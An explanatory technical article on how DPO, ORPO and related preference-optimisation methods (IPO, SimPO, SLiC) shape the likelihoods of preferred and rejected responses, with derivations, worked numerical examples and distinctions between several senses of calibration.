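# DPO, ORPO and the likelihoods they leave on preferred and rejected responses

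## What is the likelihood of a response, and what would it mean for it to be calibrated?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on choices between two answers. Each training example holds a prompt, the response a judge preferred (y_w) and the response the judge rejected (y_l). Both methods adjust the model so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. They need fewer computing resources than the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

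DPO and ORPO both act on the difference between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses. This difference can grow while both likelihoods fall, and it can grow substantially before the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. Whether the resulting likelihoods are "calibrated" depends on which of the word's several meanings one has in mind.

### From token probabilities to a likelihood

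A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

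The likelihood of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(first token | x) × p(second token | x, first token) × …

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its likelihood is their product, 0.36. A response of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has a likelihood of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. To keep the numbers manageable, researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For the three-token response, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02.

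These products form a valid probability distribution over sequences, as *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) explains, so if one response becomes less likely, the probability it loses must go to others. However, a model can put some of its probability on text that never ends, in which case the probabilities of the finite responses add up to less than one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) covers this problem at length. In practice, a cap on length removes the problem.

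### Length-normalised likelihood

Every extra token multiplies the likelihood of a response by a number no greater than one. A tiny likelihood for a long answer is not in itself an error, because the answer shares probability with many near-variants. But *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that an evaluator who picks among answer options by raw log-likelihood will often pick the shortest one. Apart from this arithmetic effect, models tend to underestimate the likelihood of longer sentences, according to *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023).

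The common remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The result is the length-normalised likelihood. Some evaluators divide by bytes instead, so that they can compare models with different vocabularies on the same scale. Normalising by length can reverse a ranking. The three-token response above has a likelihood of 0.36 and a length-normalised likelihood of 0.71. A six-token response in which every token has probability 0.8 has a lower likelihood, 0.26, but a higher length-normalised likelihood, 0.80.

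Length-normalised likelihood is not a probability of the response, as *MARS* (2024) states. Suppose every response consists of two tokens and each token is a fair coin flip. The four possible responses each have a likelihood of 0.25, and these add up to one, but their length-normalised likelihoods are 0.5 each and add up to two. Length-normalised likelihood is still a useful score. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) reports that it tracked the quality of generated summaries better than the arithmetic mean did.

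The distinction matters because DPO uses the plain likelihood, while *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a later relative of DPO, use the length-normalised one. Meng and colleagues argue that a reward made of summed log-probabilities is harmful when the preferred response is longer, because training must then inflate the probabilities of long sequences to give that response the higher reward.

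### Fine-tuning, preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference training usually starts from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers adjust the model to minimise −log p(y | x) on example responses, which raises their likelihood. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labellers. The SFT loss has no term for responses outside the training examples, and Hong and colleagues found that SFT on preferred responses alone made the rejected ones more likely too.

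Comparisons supply the missing information. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The trainers then used these pairs to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y).

To fit rewards to choices, one needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

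P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a 50% chance that the first response is preferred. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Conversely, if 80% of people prefer the first response, the rewards should differ by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs.

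This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of a reward. The InstructGPT trainers therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the rewards so that the demonstrations scored zero on average. DPO uses the same loss but replaces r with a quantity built from likelihoods, so its loss doesn't depend on the absolute level of that quantity either.

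The model also assumes that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that both assumptions fail in practice. People also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair were equally contested and the labellers judged independently, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16. A model that predicted every choice with near certainty would then be overconfident, even if it always picked the majority's favourite.

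### Four properties that go by one name

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that work on RLHF uses "calibration" in several senses. Four of them matter for DPO and ORPO, and it helps to give each its own name.

Ranking calibration means that better responses have higher likelihoods (or rewards) than worse ones. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this is enough for a reward model, so any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order will do. It is still hard for a language model to achieve. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, length-normalised likelihood ranked only about half of the model's own training pairs correctly.

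Level calibration means that each likelihood has the right absolute value. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al., 2022) describes an ideal case in which the training data contain many target responses for each prompt, and their relative frequencies set the probabilities. Most real datasets have only one response per prompt. Nobody can observe how often a particular 200-token answer ought to occur, so in practice we use a weaker test, which is whether preference training lowers the likelihood of a response that people preferred.

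Preference calibration concerns the predicted chance that one response beats another. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response. The true value might be 50% for a contentious pair and 80% for one where the preference is clear but not unanimous. A model is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that, for example, the favoured response wins 80% of the time among all the pairs for which the model predicts 80%. Calibration is usually summarised by the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins, measures the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages those gaps weighted by bin size.

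Reward models can be well calibrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, compares how often people preferred the higher-scoring response with the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the score difference. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The match was worse among high-scoring responses, which is unfortunate because further training pushes the language model toward those responses.

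Most people outside the field understand calibration as confidence calibration, which means that a model's confidence in an answer matches how often the answer is correct. The model should be right on 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. For free-text answers, the likelihood of a single response is the wrong measure of confidence, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different words. If these responses have likelihoods of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the model's confidence in Paris is their sum, 0.7. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates confidence by sampling 50 responses per question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group.

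Nakkiran and colleagues also give a reason to expect calibration from ordinary training. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. Shifting some probability away from its most likely answers on those questions would lower the negative log-likelihood loss, which both pretraining and SFT minimise. They prove that a model is confidence-calibrated exactly when no such correction can lower its loss. They conjecture that training makes the corrections that are easy to learn, and their tests support this. Nearly all the pretrained-only models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, without first writing out their reasoning.

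An invented example shows how the four differ. The table gives a model's probabilities for answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" before and after preference training on the pair Canberra and Sydney.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Sydney (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Melbourne (in no pair) | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training has corrected the ranking. The likelihood gap, the log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, has risen from −0.29 to 1.79. With log-likelihoods as rewards, the Bradley–Terry model now predicts that Canberra beats Sydney 86% of the time (0.06 divided by 0.07). If 86% of people do choose Canberra, preference calibration is perfect. But Canberra has lost four fifths of its probability, so the likelihood itself is wrong, and a model that treated many questions this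 way would be 73% confident in answers that were never right. A loss that depends only on the gap does not prevent this. *Cal-DPO* (2024) points out that the preferred response's likelihood can keep falling under DPO as long as the gap stays large.

A reward model can rank two responses correctly and still be badly calibrated. If 80% of people prefer the first response and the model scores it 5 higher than the second, the predicted chance that it is preferred is 99.3%. A model can also pass the test of preference calibration and rank responses wrongly. Suppose it predicts 60% on two equally common kinds of prompt, where the true shares are 90% and 30%. The true shares average 60%, so the model passes, but on the second kind of prompt it ranks the less popular response first. Confidence calibration can likewise coexist with bad ranking. Suppose a model puts 0.7 on one answer and 0.3 on another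 for each of ten questions, and the more probable answer is right on seven. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if each question yields a pair of the correct answer and the wrong one, it ranks three of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

There is less evidence about how often real systems have one of these properties without the other. Thies and colleagues compared expected calibration error with accuracy for reward models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints, perhaps because a small mistake in these tasks ruins the whole response.

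### Sequence likelihood calibration

Zhao and colleagues at Google meant ranking calibration when they introduced sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) in 2022, a year before DPO. They criticized maximum-likelihood training, the objective used in SFT. With a single target per prompt, this training makes plausible text likely but never compares one plausible text with another, and earlier studies had found that likelihood and quality can correlate poorly. A known symptom was that beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most likely one, produced worse output when it searched through more candidates past a certain point.

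SLiC adds a stage after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training prompt, and the method scores each candidate by its similarity to the reference text, using the model's own internal representations of the two. It then takes a better candidate y₊ and a worse one y₋ and minimises

max(0, δ − log p(y₊ | x) + log p(y₋ | x))

so that the loss disappears once the better candidate leads by the margin δ. A second term holds the model near its fine-tuned state. Zhao and colleagues tried three alternatives to this rank loss, including one that maximised expected similarity directly. On four summarisation datasets the rank loss did best, raising the average ROUGE score (a measure of word overlap with a reference text) by 4.27% over fine-tuning alone, against 3.47% for direct maximisation.

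The symptoms largely went away. Output now improved steadily as the search widened. Removing length normalisation lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 5.15% but barely changed the SLiC model's. In the final test, a model with two billion parameters improved on all eight tasks, which covered summarisation, question answering, question generation and turning structured data into text. On summarisation, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on the news dataset CNN/DailyMail but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSUM.

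This is good evidence that maximum-likelihood training leaves ranking errors that a comparison loss can repair. It is weaker evidence about quality, because SLiC trains the model towards similarity to a reference text and ROUGE also measures similarity to one. It doesn't show how high or low the likelihoods are, because the tests score only the text that the search returns.

A successor, SLiC-HF, applies the same rank loss to preferred and rejected responses. Its objective, which Meng and colleagues list beside those of DPO and ORPO, also includes −λ log p(y_w | x), an SFT term on the preferred response with weight λ. ORPO has such a term too, but DPO does not. The rank loss is pairwise, meaning that it depends only on the difference between two scores. The SFT term is pointwise, meaning that it depends on the preferred response alone, so it encourages the model to keep that response likely.

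## How does DPO turn a likelihood gap into a training signal?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that trainers can skip RLHF's separate reward model, because a language model and a frozen earlier copy of it together define a reward. The derivation solves the RLHF objective exactly, then rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the two models.

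### From reward maximisation to a loss on pairs

The last stage of RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the model p itself generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

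KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ p(y | x) log (p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))

The sum runs over every possible response. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much each unit subtracts from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a model trained to maximize reward without the penalty may collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

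RLHF trainers usually approach this objective by trial and error, sampling responses and reinforcing the good ones. But there is a formula for the best possible p. Put the penalty inside the average, divide by β and flip the sign. The task is now to minimise the average of

log (p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β = log [ p(y | x) / (p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the reference likelihood multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to one over all responses, so we divide them by their sum, which is called the partition function:

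Z(x) = Σ p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The result is a proper distribution; call it q. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(p ‖ q) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimal model is therefore q itself:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For example, three responses might have reference likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each likelihood by exp(reward/β) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Z, their sum before rounding, is 2.79, and dividing by it gives optimal likelihoods of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, the optimal model moves further from the reference and gives the best response a likelihood of 0.80.

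This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly, because for a language model Z(x) sums over more responses than anyone can enumerate. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log (p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there. However, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels. Replace p* with the model in training, ask for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

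L = −log σ( β log (p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's likelihood to the reference model's. Computing the loss takes four log-likelihoods and no sampling. Trainers can compute the two reference values in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF.

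DPO worked well from the start. When summarising Reddit posts, the DPO model beat human-written summaries in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. Lambert lists several models from 2025, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, whose developers still used DPO or a variant, but regards it as a way to get a good model rather than the best one.

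### The gradient and its weight

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log p(y_w | x) − ∇ log p(y_l | x)]

The bracket gives the direction: towards a higher likelihood for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor σ(…) in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the two rewards in the weight in the opposite order. The main text has them right.)

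At the start of training the model equals its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5, regardless of which response is more likely under the model. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and to 0.007 when it is higher by 5. If the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward.

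Rafailov and colleagues also tested a baseline without the weight, which just raises log p(y_w | x) and lowers log p(y_l | x). On summarisation, it produced output such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation, since a log-likelihood can fall without limit and, without the weight, the push on the rejected response never weakens.

The reference model's likelihoods are constants, so their gradients are zero and they don't appear in the bracket. The reference model affects training only through the weight.

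### What β does

In the RLHF objective, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it converts changes in likelihood into rewards, so a smaller β means the likelihoods must change more to produce the same reward difference. The 80% preference in the earlier example requires a reward difference of 1.39. With β = 1, the ratio p(y_w | x) / p(y_l | x) must grow to four times its value under the reference model. With β = 0.5 it must grow to sixteen times that value, and with β = 0.1 to about a million times (4¹⁰).

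Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A response's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so raising each token's probability by about 7% makes a 200-token preferred response about a million times more likely.

### What the cancellation costs

Cancelling Z(x) made the loss computable. It also removed the one term that tied the two responses in a pair to all the others. This is easier to see after rearranging the loss:

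L = −log σ( β [ log (p(y_w | x) / p(y_l | x)) − log (p_ref(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

The DPO loss depends on the model's own likelihoods for the preferred and rejected responses only through their ratio. Multiplying both likelihoods by the same factor, which adds the same constant to both log-likelihoods, leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination.

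Suppose a model initially assigns the same probabilities as its reference, 0.20 to the preferred response and 0.10 to the rejected one. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Ratio | All other responses | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| High ending | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.585 |
| Low ending | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.979 | 0.585 |

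Both likelihoods are 20 times smaller in the low ending than in the high ending, but the loss is the same, and so is the weight on the next gradient step, 0.44. In the low ending, the preferred response has lost nine tenths of its probability, and 0.979 of the total probability is on responses that nobody compared.

Both likelihoods can also fall together without limit, but because probabilities can't add up to more than one, they could rise together from the high ending by a factor of at most 2.4. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related point that pushing the rejected response's likelihood close to zero gives the lowest loss regardless of how likely the preferred response is.

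The invariance allows both likelihoods to fall, but the causes of the fall lie in how a gradient step on one response changes the likelihoods of others. Guo and colleagues note that after SFT both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so ordinary forgetting tends to lower their likelihoods, and once the gap is wide enough nothing in the loss raises them again.

Success at the task DPO optimises is therefore weak evidence about what the model will write. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a method for predicting preferences and concludes that accurate predictions do not by themselves show that the model generates better responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observes that two models can improve the same objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

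### Why a pair labelled once has no finite optimum

The gap can also be too large. Suppose 100 people judge a pair and 80 choose the first response. If z is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, the average loss is −0.8 log σ(z) − 0.2 log σ(−z), which is lowest at z = 1.39. Beyond that point, widening the gap raises the loss from the 20 dissenting votes more than it lowers the loss from the other 80.

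If only one person judged the pair, there is no vote for the rejected response, and the loss is just −log σ(z). It is 0.223 at z = 1.39, 0.007 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10, and it keeps falling as z grows. The best gap is therefore infinite, which means a likelihood of zero for the rejected response. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that this holds for any β, and that a true preference of 80% will often look like 100% when there are only a few labels.

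They illustrated it with a toy model with three possible responses, a, b and c. The data held one label per pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every value of β they tried.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. The optimum then requires only that every rejected response has probability zero and every preferred response has some probability above zero, however small. A model can meet this condition while putting nearly all its probability on text absent from the data. β affects how fast training approaches such a point, but not where training ends.

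The theorem describes what the loss pushes a model toward. A given model may not reach it, because its responses share parameters and training stops after a finite number of steps. Fisch and colleagues argue that the theorem's assumption is more realistic than it looks, because datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters.

Reward models in RLHF use the same logistic loss, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem because trainers regularise the reward model. This keeps its rewards finite, they argue, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it lacks this protection.

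### IPO sets a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gap to the quantity that RLHF and DPO maximise. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is in effect the log-odds of winning a comparison, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of winning. Log-odds have no upper bound, and raising q from 99% to 99.9% increases them about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

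Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises q itself, with the same KL penalty. Since q cannot exceed one, the penalty keeps its force even if every label is unanimous. A derivation similar to DPO's leads to a squared error:

L = ( log (p(y_w | x) / p(y_l | x)) − log (p_ref(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β) )²

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" introduces IPO, which trains the log-likelihood gap to exceed the reference model's gap by 1/(2β), where β is τ in the paper's notation. The loss penalizes overshooting this target as much as falling short. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the likelihood ratio between the preferred and rejected responses should grow to about 148 times the reference model's. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and everyone prefers the first. IPO's optimum then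 gives the first response 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% in both cases.

However, IPO's loss also depends only on the gap, so it doesn't determine the level of the likelihoods, and the high and low endings in the table get the same loss.

IPO's finite target did not produce better chat responses either when Meng and colleagues compared the methods on models with seven and eight billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own, IPO's length-corrected win rate was below DPO's in all four set-ups, for example 11.8% against 15.1% for the Mistral base model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, IPO did better than DPO in one of the four. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) nevertheless uses IPO, on the grounds that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL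 term.

### SimPO drops the reference model

SimPO, the method Meng and colleagues proposed, keeps DPO's logistic loss but removes the reference model:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log p(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log p(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so each reward is β times the log of the length-normalised likelihood. The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. It replaces the reference model's gap in DPO, which varies from pair to pair, with a single offset for all pairs. β only scales the rewards, since SimPO's loss has no reference model for the policy to stay close to. Meng and colleagues got good results with β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

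SimPO does not use a reference model, which cut training time by roughly 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with DPO. It also scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 21.5% against 15.1% for the Mistral base model and 44.7% against 40.3% for Llama-3-Instruct. Length normalisation mattered most, since without it the Mistral model's score fell to 11.9% and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero lowered the score to 16.8%.

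SimPO's loss keeps falling after the lead passes the target margin γ, so γ is not a target in IPO's sense. The loss also has its own version of the common shift. If every token in both responses becomes 1% less likely, the length-normalised gap doesn't change, even though a 100-token response becomes 2.7 times less likely and a 200-token response 7.5 times less likely.

As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the preferred responses became less likely on average. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. They suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated.

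### Does the reference model fix the level after all?

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty meant to keep the model near its reference, which would seem to rule out the low ending in the table.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that only one model can fit a full set of reward differences, which seems to support the objection. If two models had the same differences, their implicit rewards would differ by the same constant for every response to a prompt, and one model's probabilities would be the other's multiplied by a common factor. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the factor must be one and the models must be identical.

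The proof needs every response, but the training data usually contain only two per prompt. In the low ending, those two have one-twentieth of the likelihood they have in the high ending, and the rest are more likely. This changes the implicit rewards of the compared responses relative to the others, but no pair in the data contains one of the others, so the loss is the same for both endings. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example for IPO with three possible responses, only two of which are compared in the data. Infinitely many models minimise the loss, one for each way of dividing the probability between the compared pair and the third response. They also prove that the minimum is unique if the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce. Similar results hold for DPO, whose loss depends on the same gap.

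The KL penalty itself would differ between the endings. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, the divergence from the reference model is 0.14 for the high ending and 0.28 for the low one. If all the extra probability in the low ending instead goes to a single string with a reference probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 3.45. The DPO loss is 0.585 in all three cases. It would also be 0.585 if the reference model had given the two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 rather than 0.20 and 0.10, because only their ratio enters the loss.

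Guo and colleagues explain what happened to the penalty by splitting the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, into two parts. One part uses the preference labels to raise responses that win more than half their comparisons and lower the rest. The other part ignores the labels and pulls all the implicit rewards towards one another. When the pairs cover every response, this pull vanishes only if the model equals its reference, so it anchors the level of the rewards. When it is estimated from the labelled pairs alone, it depends only on the reward gaps within those pairs and no longer anchors the level. Because this part needs no labels, a trainer could in principle apply it to other responses too, and some of the losses that fix the level make use of this.

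The objection therefore holds for the objective but not for the loss that people train with. In practice, DPO models can stay close to their reference. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and measured the KL divergence from the reference on text the model generated. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The conditions were favourable because the SFT model had written the training responses, four for each of 25,000 short prompts, and the data compared every pair among the four.

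A trained model's closeness to its starting point doesn't show that the reference model keeps it there. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models, which are trained without a reference model, also stayed fairly close to their starting point. They attributed this to small learning rates, varied training data and the models' resistance to forgetting. They measured only preferred responses, so the result is little evidence of where else probability went, and they caution that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. They also found that raising β reduced the divergence more under DPO than under SimPO. This may be because, with a larger β, a smaller change in the gap is enough to shrink the weight in DPO's gradient, so the updates weaken sooner.

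## How does ORPO's odds ratio differ from DPO's likelihood ratio?

ORPO came out of an experiment on what SFT does to the responses people rejected. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not train on the rejected responses, but recorded their log-likelihood in every batch. It rose along with that of the preferred responses, and some rejected responses became more likely than the preferred ones.

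They called this miscalibration, meaning something close to ranking calibration. The problem is that the gap between the two likelihoods barely grows. The rise in both is not a fault in itself, because preferred and rejected responses are both replies in a conversation, and a model that learns to write replies will assign higher likelihood to both.

ORPO adds a term to SFT that widens the gap between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses, so that the model learns the format and the preferences in a single stage. The term compares odds, whereas DPO compares likelihoods. For the likelihood of a whole response, the two comparisons give the same number to dozens of decimal places. They differ in ORPO only because it computes the odds from length-normalised likelihoods.

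### The loss and its gradient

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Write P_w and P_l for the length-normalised likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses. The ORPO loss for one pair is

L = −log P_w − λ log σ( log (P_w / (1 − P_w)) − log (P_l / (1 − P_l)) )

The first term of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the preferred response. The second is the odds-ratio term, weighted by λ. This second term is the same Bradley–Terry loss that DPO uses, but with the log-odds of each response as its reward. ORPO has no reference model, so it needs two forward passes per pair instead of DPO's four.

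The gradient of the odds-ratio term, before multiplying by λ, is

−δ × [ ∇log P_w / (1 − P_w) − ∇log P_l / (1 − P_l) ]

where δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio). (Hong and colleagues print it without the leading minus sign, because their derivation starts from log σ when the loss is −log σ.)

Like the weight in DPO's gradient, δ is the probability of the wrong choice under the model's rewards. DPO's weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, however the model ranks the two responses. ORPO's depends only on the current likelihoods, so it starts above 0.5 when the rejected response has the higher length-normalised likelihood.

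DPO has no counterpart to the factors 1 / (1 − P), which grow with the likelihood P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues write that the denominators amplify the gradient when the likelihood is low, but their formula implies the reverse. They then write that the model adapts to preferred responses faster as the likelihood of those responses increases, which is consistent with the effect of this factor.

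The factors also break the symmetry of DPO's gradient, which raises log p(y_w | x) and lowers log p(y_l | x) with equal strength. In ORPO, the response with the higher length-normalised likelihood gets the stronger push. The push on the preferred response stays bounded as P_w rises, because δ shrinks and offsets the growing factor. Nothing offsets the factor for the rejected response, so the odds-ratio term pushes hardest on rejected text that is very likely under the model. If P_w is 0.5, the push on the rejected response has strength 1 when P_l is 0.5 and strength 9 when P_l is 0.9.

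### What 1 − P measures

If a response has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), where 1 − p is the total probability of every other response. The 1 − p term doesn't restore the link that DPO's derivation cancelled between the compared pair and all other responses, because the probability of a long response is so small that 1 − p is almost exactly 1.

Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each. The preferred one has an average log-likelihood of −1.0 nats (natural-log units) per token and the rejected one −1.2, so their total log-likelihoods are −100 and −120. The preferred response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and a computer using double precision will store one minus this as exactly 1. The table compares the possible scores. Its last column is −log σ of the log ratio, the loss a Bradley–Terry term would give.

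| Score | Preferred | Rejected | Log of the ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | e⁻¹⁰⁰ | e⁻¹²⁰ | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| Odds of the likelihood | e⁻¹⁰⁰ | e⁻¹²⁰ | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.368 | 0.301 | 0.20 | 0.598 |
| Odds of the length-normalised likelihood | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.30 | 0.554 |

With whole-response likelihoods and no reference model, this pair would provide almost no training signal, because the modest difference per token adds up to 20 nats and the loss is practically zero. Length normalisation reduces the difference enough that the sigmoid is not saturated. It also makes 1 − P affect the odds ratio, since 1 − P is now 0.632 for the preferred response and 0.699 for the rejected one.

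These numbers are no longer the probability of all other responses, which is still almost exactly 1. In the earlier example of two coin flips, each response has a length-normalised likelihood of 0.5, so 1 − P is 0.5, while the other three responses have a total probability of 0.75. Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not. That is true of odds computed from a real probability, but not of the 0.582 in the table, which belongs to a response the model will almost never produce.

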